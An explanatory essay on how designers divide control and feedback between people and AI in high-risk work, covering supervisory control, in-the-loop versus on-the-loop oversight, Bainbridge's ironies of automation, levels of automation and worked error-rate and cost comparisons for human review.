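# Design frameworks for allocating control and feedback between humans and AI in high-risk work

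## What control and feedback mean in high-risk work

When people and AI share a job, someone has to settle which decisions the person makes, which ones the AI makes, and what information passes between them. Engineers faced this problem before AI, when computers took over work that operators had done by hand in power stations, chemical plants and cockpits. Most of the concepts that designers of AI systems use today come from studies of those operators.

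The allocation of control and feedback matters most in high-risk work, where a wrong or late decision can cause death, serious injury or a major accident. Examples include setting a drug dose, landing an aircraft and shutting down a reactor. *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2023) classifies whole industries instead, and also counts serious damage to the environment or to plant. Classifying individual decisions is more useful to a designer, because a safety-critical industry also contains systems that do nothing high-risk, such as a hospital's billing software.

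### Authority, control and feedback

Authority is the right to make a decision or carry out an action. Control is authority together with the information, time and means to change the outcome. Feedback is what a person learns from the system about its state, actions, limits and confidence, so it provides some of the information that control requires. People also give feedback to AI, for instance when a radiologist corrects an AI's finding and the developer uses the correction in retraining. This second kind of feedback needs its own name because it doesn't give the radiologist any more control over the current case.

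Authority and control can come apart, with terrible results. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia the following year, and 346 people died. Investigators attributed both crashes to a new system that pushed the nose down automatically if the aircraft risked stalling. According to the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Five AI paradoxes*, the pilots lacked adequate training in turning the system off when it activated in error. Nobody had taken away their authority: they were in command, and a way to turn the system off existed. They lacked the knowledge to use it in the time they had. (The system was conventional software, but nothing in the point depends on that.)

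Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, divide the requirement more finely. On their account, a person can reliably reduce the risks of an AI system only if four conditions hold:

- **Causal power:** some action open to the person really changes the outcome.
- **Epistemic access:** the person knows that the danger is there and which action would avert it.
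- **Self-control:** the person can choose that action and carry it through.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to avert the danger.

The 737 MAX pilots lacked epistemic access. Someone whose stop button does not work lacks causal power, and Sterz and colleagues call such controls "pseudo-options". Self-control includes attention, so a job dull enough to make any normal person's mind wander undermines it. Since a person needs all four conditions together, modest gaps add up quickly. If each condition held independently 90% of the time (an invented figure), all four would hold together only about 66% of the time.

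Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, likewise treat authority as one item in a list that also includes skill, willingness and awareness of the situation. They ask separately whether an intervention is feasible, given the effort it takes, its cost and the harm a mistaken one would do. They worry most about designs that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it.

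### Supervisory control

Much of the work that people do alongside automation is what engineers call supervisory control. A person sets goals, watches, and steps in from time to time, while a machine acts from moment to moment. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a workshop report for the US National Research Council, explains the term by comparing the person to a manager who gives staff general directions. The staff turn those directions into detailed actions and send back summaries of the results.

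The supervisor plans, instructs the computer, monitors it, intervenes if necessary, and learns from what happened. These five steps form a cycle with faster and slower loops. While monitoring, the supervisor makes small adjustments at very short intervals. After intervening, the supervisor returns to instructing the computer. Learning changes the next plan only at long intervals. Feedback designed only for monitoring therefore supports only the fastest loop.

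Sheridan and Hennessy distinguish a strict sense of supervisory control from a broad one. In the strict sense, the computer closes the loop itself by acting, measuring the result and correcting, as an autopilot does when it holds an altitude. In the broad sense, the computer may only translate raw data into a display or a command into detailed movements, without responding to the results. The supervisor sees and acts through the computer in both cases and may be unable to tell them apart. A supervisor who wrongly expects the computer to correct a deviation will wait for it to do so.

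No supervisor can follow everything in a complex system, so ideally the system provides exactly the information a particular decision requires, in the most understandable form. It should also alert the supervisor to conditions that need attention and give some indication of the possible actions and their likely results. Providing the right information is probably the hardest part, because the designer has to know beforehand which decision the supervisor will face.

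### In, on and out of the loop

Three labels describe the person's role. With a human in the loop, nothing happens until a person acts or approves. With a human on the loop, the AI acts while a person watches and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, the AI acts and nobody can change that action before it takes effect.

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish a person in the loop from a person on the loop by asking what would happen without them. The person is in the loop, as a "gate", if the process would stop, and on the loop, as a "switch", if it would continue but they could have stopped or changed it. If the person is distracted or late, an AI that needs approval does not act, while an AI subject only to a veto goes ahead. Older scales of automation nevertheless put "acts if the human approves" and "acts unless the human vetoes" on neighbouring steps,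 as if the second were only slightly more automatic.

The safer default when a person does not respond depends on the situation. A pump that proposes an unusually large dose should wait for approval, but a reactor in an extreme abnormal state should act without it. Sheridan and Hennessy describe nuclear plants in which the primary safeguards trigger electronically and the operators take the follow-up actions.

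One machine can combine all three arrangements. In an example from Baum and Laux, a self-driving car asks for confirmation before it changes lanes, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. The driver may still be able to adjust the braking thresholds in advance. Baum and Laux count this as an "anticipatory" way of being on the loop, though the driver cannot intervene once the car starts braking.

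Sources differ on what counts as oversight. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) treats both in the loop and on the loop as forms of real-time oversight, and identifies the second with supervisory control. Baum and Laux reserve "oversight" for people on the loop. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) follows them, on the grounds that a person who must approve every output is part of the process and that routine approval is not oversight. This definition seems too strict, since an approver who really examines each case does reduce risk. But the warning behind it is sound, because requiring a signature does not ensure that the signer examines the output.

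"Out of the loop" has a second meaning. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, uses it, as psychologists commonly do, for people who have lost situation awareness, meaning they no longer know what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next. A pilot whose role is designed to be on the loop can still be out of it in this sense. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, trace the confusion to two different loops: a control loop, in which instructions flow back to the machine, and an information loop, in which a person only receives news. A colleague who promises to "keep you in the loop" means the second kind and expects nothing in return.

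Wilson and colleagues would rather have designers state what people can see, when they can intervene and whether the intervention has any effect. Suppose a pharmacist must approve every prescription that an AI proposes, at 180 an hour. The pharmacist is in the loop, with 20 seconds for each prescription. Now suppose the AI releases prescriptions by default but holds back the six an hour that most resemble past errors. It shows the patient's record beside each of these and sends the prescription after a delay unless the pharmacist objects. The pharmacist is now on the loop, with an average of ten minutes for each held case. The labels alone don't show which design gives the pharmacist more control. The second could well give more control over the cases that matter, but it could also give less, because an error that the AI fails to hold back goes straight to the patient.

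Almost all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described the human in the loop as today's default, and many expected a shift to the human on the loop. One, speaking of the energy industry, expected to "incrementally release the human" as confidence in the system grew. The best-known argument about the drawbacks of such a shift is more than forty years old.

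### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge criticized what the paper called the classic approach, which is to automate normal operation and leave the operator responsible for abnormal conditions.

The argument starts with designers who regard operators as unreliable and therefore automate whatever they can. The operator keeps whatever the designers could not work out how to automate. These tasks may be an arbitrary collection, but two stand out. The operator must check that the automation is working and take over when it is not.

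Operators need skill to take over from automation, and that skill fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing above and below the target. After a long period of only monitoring, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. Knowledge of the plant fades too, because people recall what they use often and retain little from a classroom without practice. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of 1983 relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

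The operator also needs an up-to-date understanding of the process, which takes time to build. Manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly must act on minimal information.

People are bad at monitoring. Vigilance experiments have shown that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can monitor instead, but then somebody must notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't help much either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

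The plant uses a computer because it does the job better than the operator, yet the operator must check that it is doing the job well, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". The operator cannot repeat the computer's calculations in real time and can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough to make those decisions, it is a doubtful standard for accepting them.

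These problems are most serious when the operator has to take over, because something is already wrong. The operator then needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual, and probably has neither. Automatic control may also have hidden the fault by compensating for it until the deviation was beyond correction. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* describes a 1985 China Airlines flight on which reliance on the autopilot during an engine failure contributed to the pilot's disorientation, and the Boeing 747 fell 30,000 feet. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which need a person least often, may need the most spending on operator training.

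Despite these problems, Bainbridge supported automation in some cases. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where shutdown is simple and cheap, and insisted on a reliable automatic response to failures that develop within seconds. The argument is also weaker for less reliable systems, because an operator who deals with alarms all day stays in practice. The paper gives no accident rates, so it does not establish that an automated plant whose supervisor is out of practice is more dangerous overall than one under manual control. Endsley cites a later study that found 26 accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots struggled to understand or work with the automation. This is good evidence that the mechanism is real, but the count leaves out the accidents that automation prevented.

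### What changes when the machine learns from data

Bainbridge's premises about people, unlike those about the machine, do not depend on how the machine works. Skills still fade and attention still lapses, and Endsley finds that the old problems with automation carry over to AI.

Bainbridge's point about checking applied "if the decisions can be fully specified", because a computer then follows the rules faster and more exactly than any person. A model that has learned from data has no such written rules. Its behaviour comes from the examples and training objective its developers supplied, so a supervisor can check only whether the output is right. A person may be better placed to do this than to check rule-following, since a doctor who has examined the patient, for example, may have evidence that the model never received. But when the output is wrong, an engineer can't find the mistake afterwards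 by tracing the logic of written rules.

Learned systems also make it hard to tell what the automation can handle. In a conventional plant, the designer knows which modes are automatic, perhaps normal running and shutdown, with start-up left to the operator. A learned system tends to become less reliable as cases stop resembling its training data, and Endsley notes that even its developers may not know its limits. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems "should fail obviously", which is difficult to arrange when a wrong answer looks like a right one.

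Operators learn from experience what to expect of a system, but those expectations can go out of date without warning when the developer retrains it. A model that is not retrained avoids this problem, although its accuracy may still drift as patients or equipment change.

Endsley also judged in 2023 that AI was "still not that intelligent" and coped poorly with novel situations. That judgement is now out of date, but AI's progress has not solved the supervisor's problem. A more capable system fails less often, so the person supervising it gets less practice and has less reason to check it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that people who learn a job while an AI agent does much of it may never acquire the underlying skill, which is what Bainbridge worried would happen to later generations.

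### The order of the design task

It is more sensible for a design team to start with the work than to start by writing "human in the loop" into its plan, which gives the person a position before the team knows what they will have to do there. The team first divides the job into functions and proposes whether a person or the AI performs each one. It then decides who has the final say when they disagree, based on how often each is wrong and how serious the errors are. Only then can it work out what the person must be told, and how fast. Next it plans overrides, including how a task passes from the AI to a person and what the system does if nobody responds. It then tests the arrangement with the people who will do the job, under realistic workload and with failures as rare as they will be in service. The team assigns responsibility last, because it is fair to hold people answerable only for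 what the tests show they can control. If the tests show that people cannot control what they would be answerable for, the team has to go back and divide the work differently.

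## Dividing the work into functions and setting a level of automation for each

Dividing a job sensibly between a human and an AI requires more than a one-line description of the job. Suppose an operator controls the heater for a sealed vessel of liquid, and the owner wants an AI to propose settings and adjust them. Too little pressure spoils the batch, and too much could burst the vessel and kill someone. "The AI runs the heater" is too vague to be a design decision, because running the heater includes reading gauges, spotting a faulty sensor, predicting the pressure, choosing a setting and checking that it worked. The AI may be better at some of these and the operator at others.

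### Breaking the job into functions

Engineers usually use task analysis to break a job into a list of functions. The analyst writes down the goal, such as keeping the pressure in range, splits it into steps, and splits those again until each is small enough to assign. The analyst also records the plan that joins the steps, such as "read the gauges every few minutes, but work out a new setting only if the trend is wrong". It helps to note what information each step needs, how long it can take, and what happens if it is done wrong or late.

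A task analysis covers only the situations the analyst thought of. Work domain analysis, which grew out of the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen's research on process control, describes the plant itself rather than the steps for operating it. The top layer of the description is the plant's purpose. Below it are the quantities that must balance (heat in, heat out), then general functions such as heating and venting, then the equipment that performs them, and finally the equipment's condition and location. If the vent valve jams and the task analysis has no procedure for it, the domain description still shows that pressure depends on heat as well as venting, so turning off the heater is another way to lower it.

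Both kinds of analysis go wrong if the analyst works from the manual. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, distinguish work as managers and designers imagine it from work as people do it. They cite a study of anaesthetic teams with new equipment for monitoring patients during heart surgery. Before each operation, technicians plugged in cables, labelled the channels, zeroed the sensors and opened a particular window, because otherwise the team couldn't follow rapid changes in blood pressure. The teams came to call the result the "normal" screen. A designer who had never watched them would probably have left this setup off the list of functions, so nobody would have been assigned to do it. *Function allocation in complex systems* gives a related reason to consult more people, since it treats allocation as a decision about the whole work system, which should concern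 the people who commission and use the system as well as its designers.

### Fitts's list

With the functions listed, the oldest way to allocate them is to ask who performs each one better. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the future of air traffic control that compared people with the machines of the day in eleven statements. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprint them, and they come to this:

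| People were better at | Machines were better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly to control signals and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Doing repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Reasoning deductively, including calculation |
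| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Engineers often call this the MABA-MABA list, short for "men are better at, machines are better at". A designer who followed it literally would automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people.

Several entries in the left-hand column are out of date. Computers have long been better than people at storing large amounts of information, and a model that learns from data reasons inductively whenever it generalizes from examples. De Winter and Dodou wrote in 2011 that people in highly automated systems kept the pattern perception, induction and improvisation, but that part of their defence is much weaker now. The 1951 report warned that nobody could foresee what machines would be able to do, so a designer who follows its spirit will measure how well the operator and the AI each perform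 the actual function.

Even an up-to-date list would not settle who should do a function that neither side does well, or that both do equally well, and it would leave out fatigue, training and motivation. Dividing work this way also tends to give people the leftover job that Bainbridge described. Yet the same report anticipated much of Bainbridge's argument, including the loss of skill. It urged "great caution" in assuming that people could take over when a complex machine broke down, and it recommended active roles for human operators.

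De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a scientific theory that explains which functions designers automate, not as a guide to engineering decisions. It does quite well as an explanation, since designers have mostly automated the routine work. But knowing what designers usually do isn't enough to decide whether to do the same in a new design. Fitts wrote in 1962 that the attempt to make a list had been "trivial and somewhat misleading".

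Some experimental evidence supports the underlying principle. In *Fitts' List Revisited* (Mol, Prendergast and colleagues, 2025), 26 people removed simulated damage from a surface with a tool held by a robot arm. The task combined two functions, positioning the tool and pressing it down, and participants tried all four ways of dividing these between themselves and the robot. They did significantly less harm to the undamaged surface when they positioned the tool and the robot pressed than when the roles were reversed. They also found the first arrangement less frustrating and less physically demanding. This is what one would predict from Fitts's list, since people are better suited to judging where to work and machines to applying a steady force.

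The participants were healthy adults aged 22 to 42 doing an on-screen task in which mistakes harmed nobody, so the result is weak evidence about rare failures. It does show that allocating functions by performance alone can miss effects on people's sense of autonomy. Participants felt they had lost much more autonomy when the robot took over positioning than when it took over force, although each change handed over one of the two functions.

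### Levels and stages

Many functions don't have to go entirely to one side. In a 1978 report on remotely operated undersea vehicles, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out ten ways of sharing a decision between a person and a computer. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, reproduces the version that later authors made standard:

| Level | What the computer does |
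|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives |
| 3 | Narrows them down to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
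| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person |

The steps differ in several ways, although they look like a single quantity increasing from top to bottom. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the person sees. Levels 5 and 6 differ in whether the person is in the loop or on it. Levels 7 to 9 give the computer the same authority and differ only in feedback. The scale has no level for an AI that acts alone and also displays every alternative it considered, which a designer might well want.

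Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, would discard levels. They object that it isn't always clear which of two actions is "higher", and that levels give the designer too little guidance. They also cite the Defense Science Board, an adviser to the US Department of Defense, which recommended that the department abandon its debate over definitions of levels. The board complained partly that people had misread the scale as if a vehicle ran at one level throughout a mission, when a mission consists of many functions, each of which can have its own division of labour at any given time. Most of this criticism no longer applies if the designer sets a level for each function rather than for the whole machine.

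When choosing the level, it helps to distinguish, as Bradshaw and colleagues do, between a machine's self-sufficiency (what it can do without help) and its self-directedness (what people allow it to do without asking). Allowing more than the machine can manage is over-trust. Allowing much less wastes its abilities, as happened when NASA engineers micromanaged early Mars rovers because a failure would have been very expensive. In high-risk work, it is often better to allow too little than too much, at least until somebody has tested the machine.

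Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, proposed a finer division. They split a function into four stages that correspond roughly to the steps a person goes through: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage gets its own level of automation. A single number would not show, for example, that an AI that reads every sensor but never adjusts the heater is highly automated at the first stage and not at all at the fourth.

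The designer proposes a level for each stage, then checks it against two sets of criteria. The primary criteria concern the person: mental workload, situation awareness, complacency (checking the automation too little because it usually works) and loss of skill. The secondary criteria include how reliable the automation is, how much harm a wrong decision or action would do, and how easily the parts fit together. If a level does badly on any of these, the designer changes it and checks again. Putting the human criteria first makes sense for the reasons Bainbridge gave.

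The *Automation* chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's human factors guidance sets a stricter rule, that designers should automate a function only if doing so improves the system's performance without reducing human involvement, situation awareness or human performance of the task. Taken literally, this would rule out nearly all automation, because automating a function reduces someone's involvement in it. The rule is more useful as a way to place the burden of proof on whoever wants to automate.

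### The heater in four stages

Suppose the AI would change the heater setting 60 times in an eight-hour shift. Fifty of the changes are small, at most 1% of the heater's range, and ten are larger. (All the figures for this machine are invented.) A first proposal might look like this:

| Stage | What the AI does | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Reads forty sensors every second and flags any that disagree | High | No person could keep up; the operator can still open any raw reading |
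| Analysing it | Forecasts the pressure for ten minutes and shows the forecast beside the recent trend | Medium | The operator needs to see the trend to judge what the AI proposes |
| Choosing | Small changes: picks the setting. Large changes: suggests one setting | Small: 7. Large: 4 | Small errors are easy to correct; large ones may not be |
| Acting | Small changes: adjusts the heater and reports it. Large changes: adjusts it after approval | Small: 7. Large: 5 | If the operator is called away, no large change happens |

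The first two stages have plain words instead of numbers because Sheridan and Verplank wrote their scale for decisions and actions.

Workload is the easiest criterion to check. If each approval takes two minutes, approving all 60 changes would take 120 minutes, a quarter of the shift, while approving only the ten large ones would take 20 minutes. Approving only the large changes is a problem for situation awareness, though, because fifty small changes in the same direction would move the heater by half its range without anyone approving them. The designer can fix this by requiring the AI to get approval once the changes it makes without approval add up to 3% in an hour.

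Complacency and loss of skill are concerns at the third stage. An operator who sees a single suggestion ten times a shift, nearly always a good one, may start approving without thinking and will rarely have to work out a setting. Moving large changes down to level 3, where the AI shows a few settings with the expected result of each, at least makes the operator compare them. If that takes three minutes instead of two, it adds ten minutes a shift. This seems worthwhile, but its effect on the operator's skill should be tested. A few hours of manual control every week would probably do more to preserve that skill.

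Applying the secondary criteria could still rule out the design. The 1% boundary is a guess until someone measures how often the AI is wrong on each side of it and how serious those errors would be. None of these levels should apply to the emergency cut-off, which should trip at a fixed pressure whatever the AI or the operator has chosen.

The level of automation can also change during operation. For instance, the AI might take over more of the adjustments when the operator is busy and hand them back afterwards. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* associates fixed allocation with older automation and presents dynamic sharing as characteristic of AI, but de Winter and Dodou cite work on dynamic sharing from 1979. Dynamic sharing is attractive when workload varies, but it adds the risk that the operator and the AI each believe the other is controlling the heater.

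A team also should not stop at the first workable allocation. *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) reports that a 2019 review by Roth and colleagues concluded that allocating functions is fundamentally about exploring trade-offs among alternatives. For the heater, the team would compare the design above with at least one in which the operator makes the small changes and the AI only warns.

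### The substitution objection

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, reject the assumption behind all these methods, that a designer can automate one function of a person's job and leave the rest unchanged. They argue that the real effects of automation are qualitative, because it transforms the work and forces people to adapt their skills and routines. Dividing up the tasks therefore can't solve the problem, however carefully the designer does it.

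In the heater example, the operator hands fifty small adjustments to the AI and keeps ten large decisions. Those ten decisions become harder, because making the small adjustments also taught the operator how the vessel was behaving that day, such as whether it was slow to warm or quick to overshoot. The operator also takes on tasks that nobody listed, such as judging the AI's proposals and noticing when its small changes drift.

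The Boeing 737 MAX suggests how dangerous it can be to assume that new software leaves the operator's job unchanged. Hollnagel and Dekker write that the software behind the two crashes was meant to smooth out differences between the MAX and earlier 737s for certification, and that the manufacturer insisted that pilots moving from those models needed no further training. But the software had given pilots a new function, recognizing when it was wrong and stopping it, and nobody had told them that it was there.

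The simplest answer from defenders of function allocation is that the four-stage model never rested on this assumption. Parasuraman and colleagues began their 2000 paper by stating that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", and their primary criteria are meant to catch such changes. In 2008 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to Dekker, Woods and Hollnagel, pointing to factual and conceptual errors in the critics' description of their approach. Most of the reply deals with a related charge, that situation awareness, workload and trust are "folk models" with no scientific standing. It describes a large body of experiments in which researchers measured all three through behaviour, physiology and self-reports. Designers need such measures to apply the primary criteria.

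*Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future* (2025) says the 2008 reply "thoroughly debunked" the critique. That is too strong, because showing that researchers can measure situation awareness in an existing system doesn't show that a designer can predict it from a table of stages and levels. The engineer David Kaber has proposed that models of this type may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, which would explain the gap between the models' predictions and what people observe. In a response to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that the models need to account for factors beyond information processing, such as teamwork and trust.

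De Winter and Dodou reply, more practically, that theories about how people and machines complement each other are hard to prove wrong and don't give designers a way to decide whether to automate a given function. Dekker and Woods want designers to ask "How do we make them get along together?", which is a good question, but designers still have to decide who or what does each task, such as setting the heater. The objection seems right that automation changes a job, but it doesn't seem to follow that designers can avoid allocating functions. Once they have allocated them, they should treat the result as a new job and do a fresh task analysis that includes the work the AI has created.

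### Who can do, support or observe each step

Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues published coactive design in 2014 as an attempt to turn the critics' question into a procedure. Its main tool is a table called an interdependence analysis, whose rows are the steps from the task analysis. For each step, the designer takes each party in turn as the one doing it and rates whether that party can do it alone, can do it but not reliably, needs help, or can't do it. The designer then rates whether each of the other parties could help, and whether that help would be essential or would only make the work faster or more reliable.

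Either the AI or the operator can decide whether a pressure sensor is faulty. If the AI decides, it can compare the sensor with the other thirty-nine, which works unless several drift together, and the operator can help by walking over to read a mechanical gauge. If the operator decides, the AI can save time by pointing out the suspicious sensor. In both cases, the AI has to show which reading it doubts, and the operator needs a way to tell the AI to ignore that reading. The four-stage table assigned information gathering to the AI but included no such channel.

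Johnson and colleagues sort these requirements into three kinds. Each party must be able to observe what the other is doing, predict what it will do next, and direct it. Observation is useful even to someone who can't do the step themselves. For example, an operator who can't produce the AI's forecasts can still see that yesterday's were all too low.

The method takes effort because, with two parties, every step needs four ratings, two for doing it and two for helping. A job of 20 steps therefore needs 80 ratings. Adding a third party raises this to nine per step, or 180 in all. The ratings are also the designer's own judgements, so if the designer overrates the AI, the table will contain wrong entries even if it looks neat. Johnson's group used the method to win a 2013 US government competition for simulated disaster robots. This is encouraging, but one team's win doesn't show how much the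 method contributed.

Shneiderman objects to the language of teamwork used by Johnson and colleagues, writing that computers "are not teammates, collaborators, or co-active partners", out of concern that such language blurs who is responsible. *HCAI* takes a middle position, allowing that AI may be both tool and collaborator as long as people keep the leading role and final authority. The designer can use the table without settling this question, because the operator needs a way to reject a bad sensor in either case.

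### High automation with high human control

Shneiderman developed his framework in response to the ten-step scale, on which more automation always seems to mean less human control. He separates the two and makes them the axes of a square, with automation increasing from left to right and human control from bottom to top. The aim for complex and poorly understood tasks is the upper right corner, where both are high. A phone camera, for example, sets focus and exposure by itself, shows the result continuously, and lets the user tap to focus on a different point.

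Devices for delivering painkillers illustrate all four corners. A simple drip delivers a fixed amount, with little automation and little control. A more automated pump sets doses using body sensors, but sensors can't measure how much pain the patient feels. A third design lets the patient squeeze a trigger for each dose, then blocks further doses for six to ten minutes. It also limits the total over one to four hours. In the fourth design, the patient still squeezes the trigger, but machine learning sets a suitable dose and the pump gives the reason for any limit. A hospital control centre monitors hundreds of these pumps.

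The third pump has limits because Shneiderman thinks there can be too much human control as well as too much automation. Aircraft have similar limits. Reverse thrust engages only once a strain gauge in the landing gear detects that the plane is on the ground, and few pilots would want the authority to use it earlier.

Two axes improve on a single ten-step scale because they prompt the designer to consider arrangements that the scale leaves out. It is less clear whether the axes are independent. The fourth pump scores high on both because the patient controls one function, when to ask for a dose, and the machine controls another, how large the dose is. For dose size alone, giving the machine the choice reduces the patient's control unless the patient can also change the result. Shneiderman acknowledges that objective measures of control and autonomy do not yet exist, so a product's place on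 the square is for now partly a matter of opinion.

Human control and automation stop being independent when events happen faster than people can react. Shneiderman puts airbags, anti-lock brakes and pacemakers in the lower right corner because with them "there is no time for human intervention or control". Control requires time to act, so adding a display or override button can't move an airbag to the upper right.

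A designer can calculate where this limit falls. Suppose a heater fault would bring the vessel to its pressure limit in 90 seconds. The operator needs 5 seconds to notice, 30 to understand, 10 to decide and 5 to act, and the vessel takes 20 to respond. The total is 70 seconds, so the operator can prevent the accident with 20 seconds to spare. Suppose the owner then fits a more powerful heater, and a fault would bring the vessel to its pressure limit in only 45 seconds. Even a display that cut the time for understanding from 30 seconds to 10 would leave the total at 50 seconds, so the operator would still be too late.

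The designer could slow the machine down again or, if the AI can forecast the fault, warn the operator before it develops. Otherwise the AI has to cut the heat by itself, and the operator is left with what Baum and Laux call anticipatory control, which here means setting in advance the pressure at which the AI cuts the heat.

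## Deciding by error rates and costs who has the final say

When the operator has time to act, the team still has to settle whose decision stands if the operator and the AI disagree. A common approach is to leave more of the decision to people as the danger rises. For example, the framework in *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) puts a person in the loop if an AI system's risk is rated medium or high, and on the loop if it is rated low. High risk is a good reason to take care over the choice, but it doesn't show which choice is safer, because a person who can correct a dangerous error can also replace a right answer with a dangerous one. Leaving aside other reasons for human authority, such as accountability, the choice depends on how often a person does each and how much harm that prevents or causes.

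### When review lowers the number of errors

Suppose the AI errs at rate *e* and a person reviews every answer with the power to change it. The person catches a share *c* of the AI's errors and wrongly overturns a share *w* of its correct answers. The errors that remain are those the person missed plus those the person introduced:

joint error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

Without review the rate would be *e*. Review therefore lowers it only if *w* is below *ce*/(1 − *e*).

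Take an AI that errs 4% of the time and a reviewer who catches half of its errors and wrongly overturns 3% of its correct answers. Over 10,000 decisions, this happens:

| | AI alone | With human final say |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors that stand | 400 | 200 |
| Correct answers wrongly overturned | 0 | 288 |
| Total errors | 400 | 488 |

The error rate rises from 4% to 4.88%, although the reviewer sounds competent. The AI gives 24 correct answers for every wrong one, so overturning even a small share of the correct answers adds many errors. To keep the error rate from rising above 4%, this reviewer could overturn no more than about 2.1% of the correct answers.

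Reviewers have to meet a stricter standard as the AI improves. If the AI's error rate falls to 1% and the reviewer still catches half of the errors, the break-even figure falls to about 0.5%. A reviewer who made the work safer before an upgrade may therefore make it more dangerous afterwards, even if they review in the same way.

Catching an error here means replacing it with the right answer, so a pharmacist who rejects one wrong dose but enters another wrong dose has not caught the error. The team also has to measure *c* and *w* separately, because a single score for the reviewer would not show the balance between them. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring an AI as a signal detection task, in which psychologists count misses and false alarms separately. A reviewer who becomes more suspicious will usually raise both *c* and *w*.

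### Weighing errors by cost

In the example, the reviewer prevents 200 errors and introduces 288. Review is still worthwhile if the average error prevented would be more than 1.44 times as harmful as the average error introduced.

For the heater, suppose the AI's errors mostly push the pressure too high, while the operator's wrong overturns mostly spoil a batch. If a spoiled batch counts as 1 unit of harm and a dangerous pressure as 10, the AI alone would cause 4,000 units of harm in 10,000 decisions. With the operator's review, the total is 200 × 10 + 288 × 1, or 2,288, so review cuts the harm by more than 40% even though it adds 88 errors. If the harms are reversed, so that the AI's errors spoil batches and the operator's wrong overturns cancel necessary cuts in heat, the AI alone causes 400 units of harm, and review raises this to 3,080.

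When one error is this much worse than the other, who has the final say can depend on the direction of the change. The operator could be free to turn the heat down at any time but need a colleague's agreement to turn it up against the AI's advice.

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, gave the general form of this comparison. To decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures, the designer needs each one's miss and false-alarm rates, the cost of each kind of mistake, and how often failures occur. The same method can compare ways of combining the person and the machine.

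*CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* provides rates for an AI and an emergency physician who read the same chest X-rays. If a finding counts when either of them flags it, they catch 90% of real findings and clear 90% of normal images. If both must flag it, they catch 45% and clear 99.5%. Suppose 100 images in 1,000 are abnormal. The "either" rule then gives 10 misses and 90 false alarms, while the "both" rule gives 55 misses and about 5 false alarms. The "both" rule makes fewer mistakes, but the "either" rule does less harm if a miss is worse than about two false alarms. That is easy to accept when the miss could be a collapsed lung. If only 10 images in 1,000 were abnormal, a miss would have to be worse than about 21 false alarms. (These rates come from a simulation that assumes the two readers decide independently.)

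*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) evaluates an AI used in Germany's breast screening programme. The AI tagged some mammograms as normal but left the final decision to radiologists. In the group where radiologists used the AI, it tagged 154,891 examinations as normal. Radiologists still recalled 1,905 of these women for further tests, and 20 of them had cancer. That is about 94 unnecessary recalls for each cancer found. If all errors counted equally, the radiologists should have accepted every normal tag. But a missed cancer does more harm than an unnecessary recall, and many people would accept 94 such recalls, few of which led to a biopsy, to find one cancer.

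The comparison also depends on the radiologists' time. They spent an average of 39 seconds on each examination tagged normal, so reading all of them once took roughly 1,680 hours, or 84 hours per cancer found. A screening programme short of radiologists might find more cancers by using those hours elsewhere.

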